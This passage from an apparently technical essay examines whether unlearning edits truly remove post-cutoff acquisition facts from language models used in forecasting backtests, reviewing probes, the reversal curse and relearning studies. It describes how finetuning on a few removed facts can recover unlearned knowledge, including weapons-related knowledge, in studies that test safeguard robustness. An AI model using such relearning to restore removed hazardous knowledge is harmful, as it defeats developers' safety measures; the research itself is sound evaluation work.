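If the model answers "unknown", $P_{\text{up}} + P_{\text{down}}$ should be near zero, whereas a forced choice between "up" and "down" would make it guess. But an edit that only taught the model to say "unknown" would lower this sum without removing the fact, so the paper also checks whether $P_{\text{up}} - P_{\text{down}}$ predicts how the shares moved.

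Mergers have obvious guesses just as economic growth has long runs. Suppose the original model names both Family Dollar, which Dollar Tree bought, and Abiomed, which Johnson & Johnson bought, in 90 per cent of its answers. A model that knew nothing of either deal might name Family Dollar 40 per cent of the time, because both companies run discount chains, and Abiomed 2 per cent. These numbers are invented. The share of the excess that an edit removes is

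$$\frac{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{edited}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{ignorant}}}$$

where each $m$ is a naming rate. If the edited model names both companies 20 per cent of the time, the edit has removed 80 per cent of the excess for Abiomed but 140 per cent for Family Dollar. A researcher who expected zero from an ignorant model would treat the two results as equally incomplete, and might strengthen the correction when the Family Dollar forecast already needed weakening.

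Dated models could supply the ignorant rates, since ChronoGPT has a version for every year in the sample. But they are so much weaker than Gemma 3 27B that a low naming rate might only reflect their limited knowledge of medical devices. Arunkumar and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their comparison, where the modern models differ from the dated ones in size as well as cutoff.

The original Gemma, asked about deals announced after its training text ended, may be a better stand-in. It has the same general knowledge and can't have learned those outcomes. The later deals would have to resemble the 41 in size and industry, and there wouldn't be many, since Merchant and Levy's search found 294 deals in under 15 years, about 20 a year. Merchant and Levy also chose their 41 using the forecasting prompt, so those deals may be easier to guess than average, and the later deals could give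 a baseline that is slightly too low. Analysts' lists of likely purchases from before each announcement would help identify the obvious deals.

The backtest should get worse when an edit removes hindsight, but Arunkumar and colleagues found that detecting this takes far more data than economists usually have. They had eight models that could have seen later outcomes read central-bank documents, then added the readings to a forecast of economic growth. Compared with readings from dated models, these changed the forecast error by anywhere from a 0.9 per cent increase to a 3.4 per cent reduction. With 150 forecasts covering 50 quarters, their test could reliably detect only differences of about 9 to 13 per cent. An unchanged backtest score is therefore poor evidence that an edit failed, or that there was no hindsight to remove.

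### What each measure can miss

| Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Change in one token's logit | The same shift in every other token, which cancels the effect |
| Right name's logit minus a rival's | Damage that lowers both names equally |
| Length-normalised log-probability | An unlikely first token, hidden by near-certain later ones |
| Share of answers naming the company | Knowledge that appears only in other questions or under other names |
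| True-or-false probability | A general tendency to answer "True" |
| Leak@k | Whether an ignorant model would also have guessed the answer |
| MMLU score | Lost knowledge about companies and industries |
| Backtest accuracy | Amounts of hindsight too small for the sample to detect |

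## What the edit leaves behind

A model that no longer names Activision Blizzard in its forecasts may still retain information about the deal. Its answers to other questions can reflect the purchase, and a little further training may make it name the company again. Counting how often its forecasts name the company would miss both problems.

### Five probes for one deal

After editing a model's answer to the direct question "Who bought Activision Blizzard?", a researcher could ask it five other questions to see whether its other answers changed too.

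| Probe | Question | Answer if the model knows of the deal | Answer if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | Name the buyer in the 2022 Activision Blizzard takeover. | Microsoft | A guess |
| Reversed | Which games publisher did Microsoft agree to buy in January 2022? | Activision Blizzard | A guess |
| Consequence | Which company ultimately owns Call of Duty? | Microsoft | Activision Blizzard |
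| Two-step | Who runs the company that agreed to buy Activision Blizzard? | Satya Nadella | A guess |
| Forecast | Which two or three companies might Microsoft most consider buying in 2022? | Activision Blizzard, too often | Activision Blizzard, sometimes |

The reworded, reversed and two-step questions all indicate that an acquisition took place. A model trained without any information about the deal might still guess Microsoft, so a correct answer does not always mean the edit failed. The consequence question gives fewer clues because it mentions neither a deal nor a buyer.

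Merchant and Levy report results only for the forecast probe, so their experiment does not show how the corrected model would answer the other four. Their screening question, "What firms did Microsoft acquire in 2022?", has the reversed form, but they used it to choose deals before the edit. They used "What firm bought Activision Blizzard in 2022?" only as training data for the small models.

### Questions with more than one step

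A two-step question can depend on a forgotten fact without asking for it. In *Breaking Chains*, Choi and colleagues give the example "What is the birthplace of Tesla's CEO?" Answering it requires knowing that Elon Musk runs Tesla and that he was born in Pretoria. A model that has forgotten who runs Tesla should fail this question too.

Researchers took chains of two to four facts from MQuAKE, a set of questions based on Wikidata. They trained two small chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-Mini, to forget 523 single facts, then asked multi-step questions whose chains included a forgotten fact. A model passed a question if it ranked the correct answer first. The table gives the percentage of questions each model passed before and after NPO combined with training on retained facts.

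| | Direct, forgotten | Multi-step, forgotten | Direct, retained | Multi-step, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 99.2 | 98.1 | 98.9 | 98.3 |
| Llama, edited | 66.8 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| Phi, original | 89.1 | 81.4 | 87.7 | 81.5 |
| Phi, edited | 36.6 | 88.5 | 73.3 | 90.2 |

Phi lost more than half its score on the direct questions but did better than before on the multi-step ones. Gradient ascent and training to say "I don't know" gave similar results. Without the training on retained facts, all three methods badly damaged both models, which then correctly answered no more than a third of the questions even about facts they were meant to keep.

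These figures probably overstate how much knowledge survived, because a model can reach the right final answer without the forgotten fact. When asked for the continent of the country that the rugby club Castres Olympique comes from, the original Llama wrongly placed the club in the United Kingdom but still answered "Europe". A two-step probe for an acquisition should therefore have an answer that is hard to guess. "Who runs the company that bought Activision Blizzard?" is a better probe than "In which country is the buyer based?"

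The results also differed for written answers, which Choi and colleagues scored by how many of the correct answer's words they contained. For Phi, the score on multi-step questions fell from 52.6 to 26.9 for forgotten facts, but also from 53.8 to 31.9 for retained facts, so most of the drop was general damage to the model. Larger forget sets also lowered the multi-step scores for both forgotten and retained facts.

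Choi and colleagues propose a remedy called MUNCH. GPT-4o splits the question into single steps, the original model answers each step, and the edited model scores how likely each answer is. If any score is very low, the system refuses to reply. With Llama and NPO, this cut the pass rate on forgotten multi-step questions from 90.0 to 7.4 per cent, and on retained ones from 95.4 to 86.2. The same check could flag forecasts whose reasoning relies on a forgotten deal, although a refusal itself is no use to a forecaster.

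All of these edits changed the model's weights. Divergence decoding adjusts the large model's logits instead, but its arithmetic suggests a similar weakness. It lowers the logit for "Satya" only if the forget model gives that name a higher probability than the retain model does. The forget model would have to combine the deal it learned in finetuning with the name of Microsoft's chief executive, and a model with 4 billion weights may not manage that in a single step. The large model's answer would then go uncorrected. If the large model writes out its steps, the correction can act earlier, when the model is about to write "Microsoft".

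### Facts that imply the missing one

A model can also retain enough related facts for someone to work out a forgotten one. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, the study picked 200 YAGO3-10 facts that the model had already learned. YAGO3-10 is a collection of over a million facts drawn largely from Wikipedia and Wikidata.

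After the edit, they questioned the model about facts near the forgotten one, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as the permitted answers. They kept each related fact that the model accepted with no more uncertainty than a coin toss, and followed the links up to three steps from the subject. Another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then read the surviving facts and rated from 0 to 5 how strongly they implied the forgotten one. The effectiveness of an edit is

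$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f(G) - f(G')}{f(G)}\right]$$

where $G$ is the set of supporting facts that the original model accepts, $G'$ the set that the edited model accepts, and $f$ the rating. An effectiveness of 1 means that nothing implies the forgotten fact any more, and 0 means that the edit changed nothing. For comparison, Wei and colleagues also calculated it from the model's confidence in the forgotten fact alone. The last column of the table gives the share of unrelated neighbouring facts on which the model kept its answer.

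| Edit | Forgotten fact alone | With related facts | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NPO on sentences | 0.181 | 0.010 | 0.989 |
| Llama, NPO on questions | 0.690 | 0.585 | 0.936 |
| Llama, gradient ascent on questions | 0.796 | 0.622 | 0.262 |
| Qwen, NPO on sentences | 0.389 | 0.244 | 0.943 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent on questions | 0.474 | 0.289 | 0.929 |

The third row shows an edit to all the weights, and the other rows show edits to a small add-on. In most of the 40 combinations of model, method and training format, effectiveness fell by at least a fifth once the judge saw the related facts.

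One forgotten fact was that B+H Architects designed Brookfield Place in Toronto. The edit lowered the model's confidence in this fact, but the model still affirmed that the firm is known for its connection with Brookfield Office Properties, and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the forgotten fact from these two claims. This was a good guess rather than a deduction, since a property company may hire many architects.

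The judge seems fairly reliable. On 50 facts, its ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students. The students sometimes missed connections in sets of 50 to 100 facts, and the judge occasionally missed a chain that people saw. If the judge can work out a fact from a list, the evidence is there, but the edited model may not combine it when making a forecast. The risk is greater for models that reason in writing. In the ShadowBench experiment described earlier, they often worked out the names they had been made to forget.

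Wei and colleagues also set a stricter standard than a forecaster needs. They count an edit as incomplete whenever the remaining facts imply the forgotten one, even if a retrained model would have those facts too. For a backtest, the date of a related fact matters more than whether it implies the forgotten one. The model should keep Microsoft's interest in mobile games, which was public in 2021, even though it hints at the deal. But it should forget that Microsoft owns Call of Duty, which has only been true since 2023. A researcher could run the same search around each acquisition, sort the surviving facts by date and add the later ones to the forget set.

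### The reversal curse

Language models often learn a fact in only one direction. A model that learns "Microsoft bought Activision Blizzard" may answer "What did Microsoft buy?" but not "Who bought Activision Blizzard?", while a person who learned the same fact could answer both. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* and tested for it using invented celebrities.

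Researchers finetuned GPT-3 on statements such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. When asked who composed the piece, the largest model gave the right name 96.7 per cent of the time. Given the name, it produced the description only 0.1 per cent of the time. For other facts, the training statements put the name first, and the model, given only the description, assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

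This is less surprising given how training adjusts logits. Training on the sentence "Activision Blizzard was bought by Microsoft" raises the logit for "Microsoft" after a mention of Activision. The model never has to predict "Activision" after reading "Microsoft" in that sentence, so training doesn't directly raise that logit.

The same effect is weaker for real facts. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79 per cent of the time. They then gave it the parents it had named and asked for their famous children. It succeeded for 33 per cent, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. The training text presumably names the celebrity first far more often than the parent. News reports about a large acquisition name the two companies in both orders, so a large model has probably learned both.

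*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the reverse of a fact by pairing each relation with its inverse, so the reverse of "Microsoft bought Activision Blizzard" is "Activision Blizzard was bought by Microsoft". Swapping only the names would give "Activision Blizzard bought Microsoft", which is false. The paper is about models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right, but its definition applies to any model.

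The reversal curse still affected standard training in April 2026. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested several models, including Gemma 3 4B, the size that Merchant and Levy used for their small models. The training data presented many facts in both orders, to teach the model that the relation was reversible, but presented the test facts in only one order. After standard training, accuracy on the reversed test questions was near zero.

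It helped to modify the finetuning so that each full sentence came after a copy with some words hidden, which the model had to work out from the rest. Gemma 3 4B then correctly answered 45.0 per cent of the reversed questions about invented celebrities and 16.7 per cent of those comparing nonsense creatures. Accuracy fell to zero when the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question asked for.

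Even a model that could answer in both directions seemed to store each direction separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the model's internal activations for a fact and for its reverse, and found them far apart. Given the difference between the activations for two facts, a simple classifier couldn't tell whether the second fact was the reverse of the first or unrelated to it. The test could detect only linear patterns, so a more complicated link may exist.

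These experiments are about learning facts, and removing them may work differently. But if the two directions are separate, an edit trained on "Who bought Activision Blizzard?" could leave the answer to "What did Microsoft buy?" unchanged, and the forecasting prompt uses that second direction. The results also strengthen the case for adding training questions whose answer is the acquired company.

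The reversal curse doesn't apply to facts in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could reverse a statement given there. A model that writes "Activision Blizzard now belongs to Microsoft" in its reasoning can therefore use the fact in either direction for the rest of its answer.

### Retraining on some of the removed facts

Probes can show that a model doesn't produce a fact under the wordings tried. A relearning test looks for facts that no wording brings out. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, begin with an exact definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the model's weights and $U$ the edit. The edit has removed the answer if

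$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If the true year had been 1949 and the model had learned that instead, a complete edit would leave weights that look just the same, apart from the randomness of training.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment. They take a list of facts that have little to do with one another and apply the edit to all of them. They then retrain the edited model on four-fifths of the list and ask about the remaining fifth. Knowing when one event happened doesn't reveal when another did, so the retraining shouldn't teach the held-out answers. If the model now gives those answers, they must still have been in its weights, and the retraining only undid a general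 habit of withholding them. The recovery rate is

$$\frac{\text{edited model's accuracy on held-out facts after retraining}}{\text{original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining}}$$

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 held out. Three data sets covered knowledge from the model's original training: the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and questions related to dangerous weapons. A fourth contained random birthdays for invented people, which the model had first learned through finetuning.

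Three edits were tested, each tuned to reduce the model's accuracy on retained questions by no more than 5 per cent. The first was gradient difference, the second trained the model on every wrong answer to each question, and the third, RMU, disrupts the model's internal activations when it processes text on the subject to be forgotten. For knowledge the model learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with all three.

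A recovery rate of 88 per cent slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because the questions were multiple choice and a model can get some right by guessing. For example, an original model might score 90 per cent and the edited model 79 per cent after retraining. If guessing would score 25 per cent, the edited model has still recovered about 83 per cent of what the original knew beyond guessing. Retraining restored knowledge of the years of events even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy to 25 per cent on questions about facts the model was meant to keep.

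The birthdays gave a different result, which Deeb and Roger at first missed because their data set listed some names more than once with different birthdays. With that data set, they could recover the removed facts. A reviewer's comment led them to the mistake, and they rebuilt the data set and repeated the experiment. The recovery rate fell below 35 per cent for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but stayed high for RMU. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2 per cent after the same retraining, so the first two methods seem to have removed nearly all the information.

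The retraining could have missed birthdays that were still in the model, but another experiment makes this less likely. Deeb and Roger taught the model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it forget them by changing only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays was 35 per cent after the edit, and retraining quickly raised it to 83 per cent. The test can still fail if an edit hides each fact in a different way, so a low recovery rate is weaker evidence that the facts are gone than a high rate is that they remain.

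### Why real deals may be harder to remove

Gemma learned about acquisitions in its original training, so the 88 per cent figure is more relevant. Deeb and Roger suspect that finetuning makes shallow changes that another round of finetuning can easily reverse. It might also matter that the birthdays were random, since random facts have few connections to anything else, although the exact year of a historical event is nearly as isolated and the model did recover the years.

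This casts doubt on how well results from TOFU carry over to real deals. TOFU's facts about invented authors are also added by finetuning, and they supplied most of the evidence that distilled divergence decoding comes close to a retrained model. The distilled model did well on Leak@K, but that test samples repeatedly without retraining, so an edit could pass it for invented authors and still leave real acquisitions easy to recover. Only one data set showed that finetuned facts are easier to remove, and RMU was an exception even there, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

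A relearning test for the acquisitions would be easy to set up. A researcher could distil the correction for the deals in set A into the large model, retrain it on about four-fifths of those deals and ask it who bought the remaining companies. Five such runs, each holding out different deals, would test every deal once. Charter's two cable purchases should be in the same group, and so should Gilead's two drug companies, because learning about one makes the other easier to guess. Retraining a model that never knew the deals in the same way would show how many answers come from guessing. With about 20 deals, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points either way, which is still small enough to tell a recovery rate near 90 per cent from one near the guessing rate.

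The test is unnecessary for divergence decoding without distillation. The large model's weights don't change, so switching off the two small models restores its knowledge of every deal at once.

### Matching the ideal model's answers

If the problem lies in imperfect edits, a model trained to answer exactly like the retrained one should have nothing left to recover. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using models small enough to retrain.

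Researchers trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, intending to make it forget the Korean. They trained a second model on only the English, as the ideal to compare against. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two models' outputs were nearly identical. They trained a third model the same way, starting from random weights.

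All three models now behaved alike, but they differed in how fast they learned Korean with further training. The formerly bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. The same thing happened when multiplication and division were the skills to forget and addition and subtraction were the skills to keep.

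Merchant and Levy's distillation resembles the less successful arrangement because their student starts as a copy of the original model. Even if the two small models produced a perfect correction, the deals would probably still be recoverable from the student.

Lee and colleagues then replaced the ideal teacher with one a developer could actually make, by applying an ordinary unlearning method to a model. Distilling that model into a randomly initialized student again made relearning much slower. The quality of the edit still mattered, since in the arithmetic experiment the method that began with a worse balance between forgetting and retaining also produced a student less resistant to relearning.

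Starting from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the edited model and then repairing it by distillation. With the edited model's weights $\theta$ and random noise $N$, the damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1 - s)\,\theta + s\,b\,N$$

where $s$ sets how much of the old model to discard and $b$ the strength of the noise. At $s = 0$ the model is intact, and at $s = b = 1$ it is completely random. The edited model then serves as the teacher until the damaged copy has regained at least 95 per cent of its performance on retained tasks. More damage made the forgotten ability harder to relearn but took longer to repair.

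At its strongest setting, this method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the compute that retraining took. A forecaster with enough compute to do this for a model like Gemma 3 27B would do better to use somewhat more and train a model on text that stops at the right date.

Lighter damage needs less repair but gives less protection. Lee and colleagues tried $s = 0.25$ without noise on Gemma 2 2B, using questions about biological and cyber weapons. Relearning became slower, but the model scored on average 4.88 per cent lower on MMLU. They attribute the drop to too little repair, which used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original training. Most of their evidence concerns broad abilities in very small models, and knowledge of a single acquisition may behave differently from knowledge of a whole language.

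### Whether a forecaster needs removal

Relearning tests come from work on dangerous knowledge, where someone may deliberately retrain a published model to recover that knowledge. In a backtest, nobody is trying to extract the Activision deal from the model, and only the forecasts count. Deeb and Roger distinguish deliberate attacks from ordinary use, where the question is how often the model outputs the information by accident. They also accept that safety may not strictly require removing the information.

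Merchant and Levy argue in their follow-up that changing a model's weights is often unnecessary and tends to harm its other abilities. They base this on benchmark scores, which are weak evidence of whether a fact indirectly influences a forecast.

I would accept suppression on the condition that it covers every route from the fact to the forecast.

 

Which routes matter depends on what the backtest forecasts. If it only forecasts which companies Microsoft might buy, Merchant and Levy's forecast probe covers the main route. Microsoft's 2024 gaming revenue is a harder case. The small models learned about the deal from questions about who bought what and why, so their logits for the digits of a revenue figure may hardly differ. The large model could then give a figure that includes Activision's sales without naming the company. Instructions to ignore later events failed most often on this kind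 of causal question, and an edit aimed at names may fail in the same way.

A researcher can check such a forecast by asking for it three times in separate conversations. One prompt is the ordinary question, another adds that Microsoft will buy Activision Blizzard, and the last adds that Activision Blizzard will stay independent. If the three revenue forecasts are $R$, $R_{\text{yes}}$ and $R_{\text{no}}$, the probability of a deal implied by the ordinary forecast is

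$$\frac{R - R_{\text{no}}}{R_{\text{yes}} - R_{\text{no}}}$$

Suppose the model forecasts $24 billion with the deal and $16 billion without it. An ordinary forecast of $17.6 billion implies a 20 per cent chance of a deal, which a well-informed person might have given in 2021. A forecast of $24 billion implies certainty, so the deal is still influencing the forecast. The check works only if the model uses the added assumptions, and it probably isn't using them if $R_{\text{yes}}$ and $R_{\text{no}}$ are almost equal. The check also can't detect other hindsight that raises or lowers all three forecasts, such as knowledge of how well Xbox consoles sold.

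Suppression is less safe when someone trains the model again after the edit. A fund might distil the correction into Gemma and then finetune that model on examples of good acquisition forecasts. If the examples include a few of the forgotten deals, this finetuning is very close to Deeb and Roger's relearning test and could bring back the other forgotten deals. The fund should do its own finetuning before the edit if it can. If it can't, it should repeat all five probes after finetuning.
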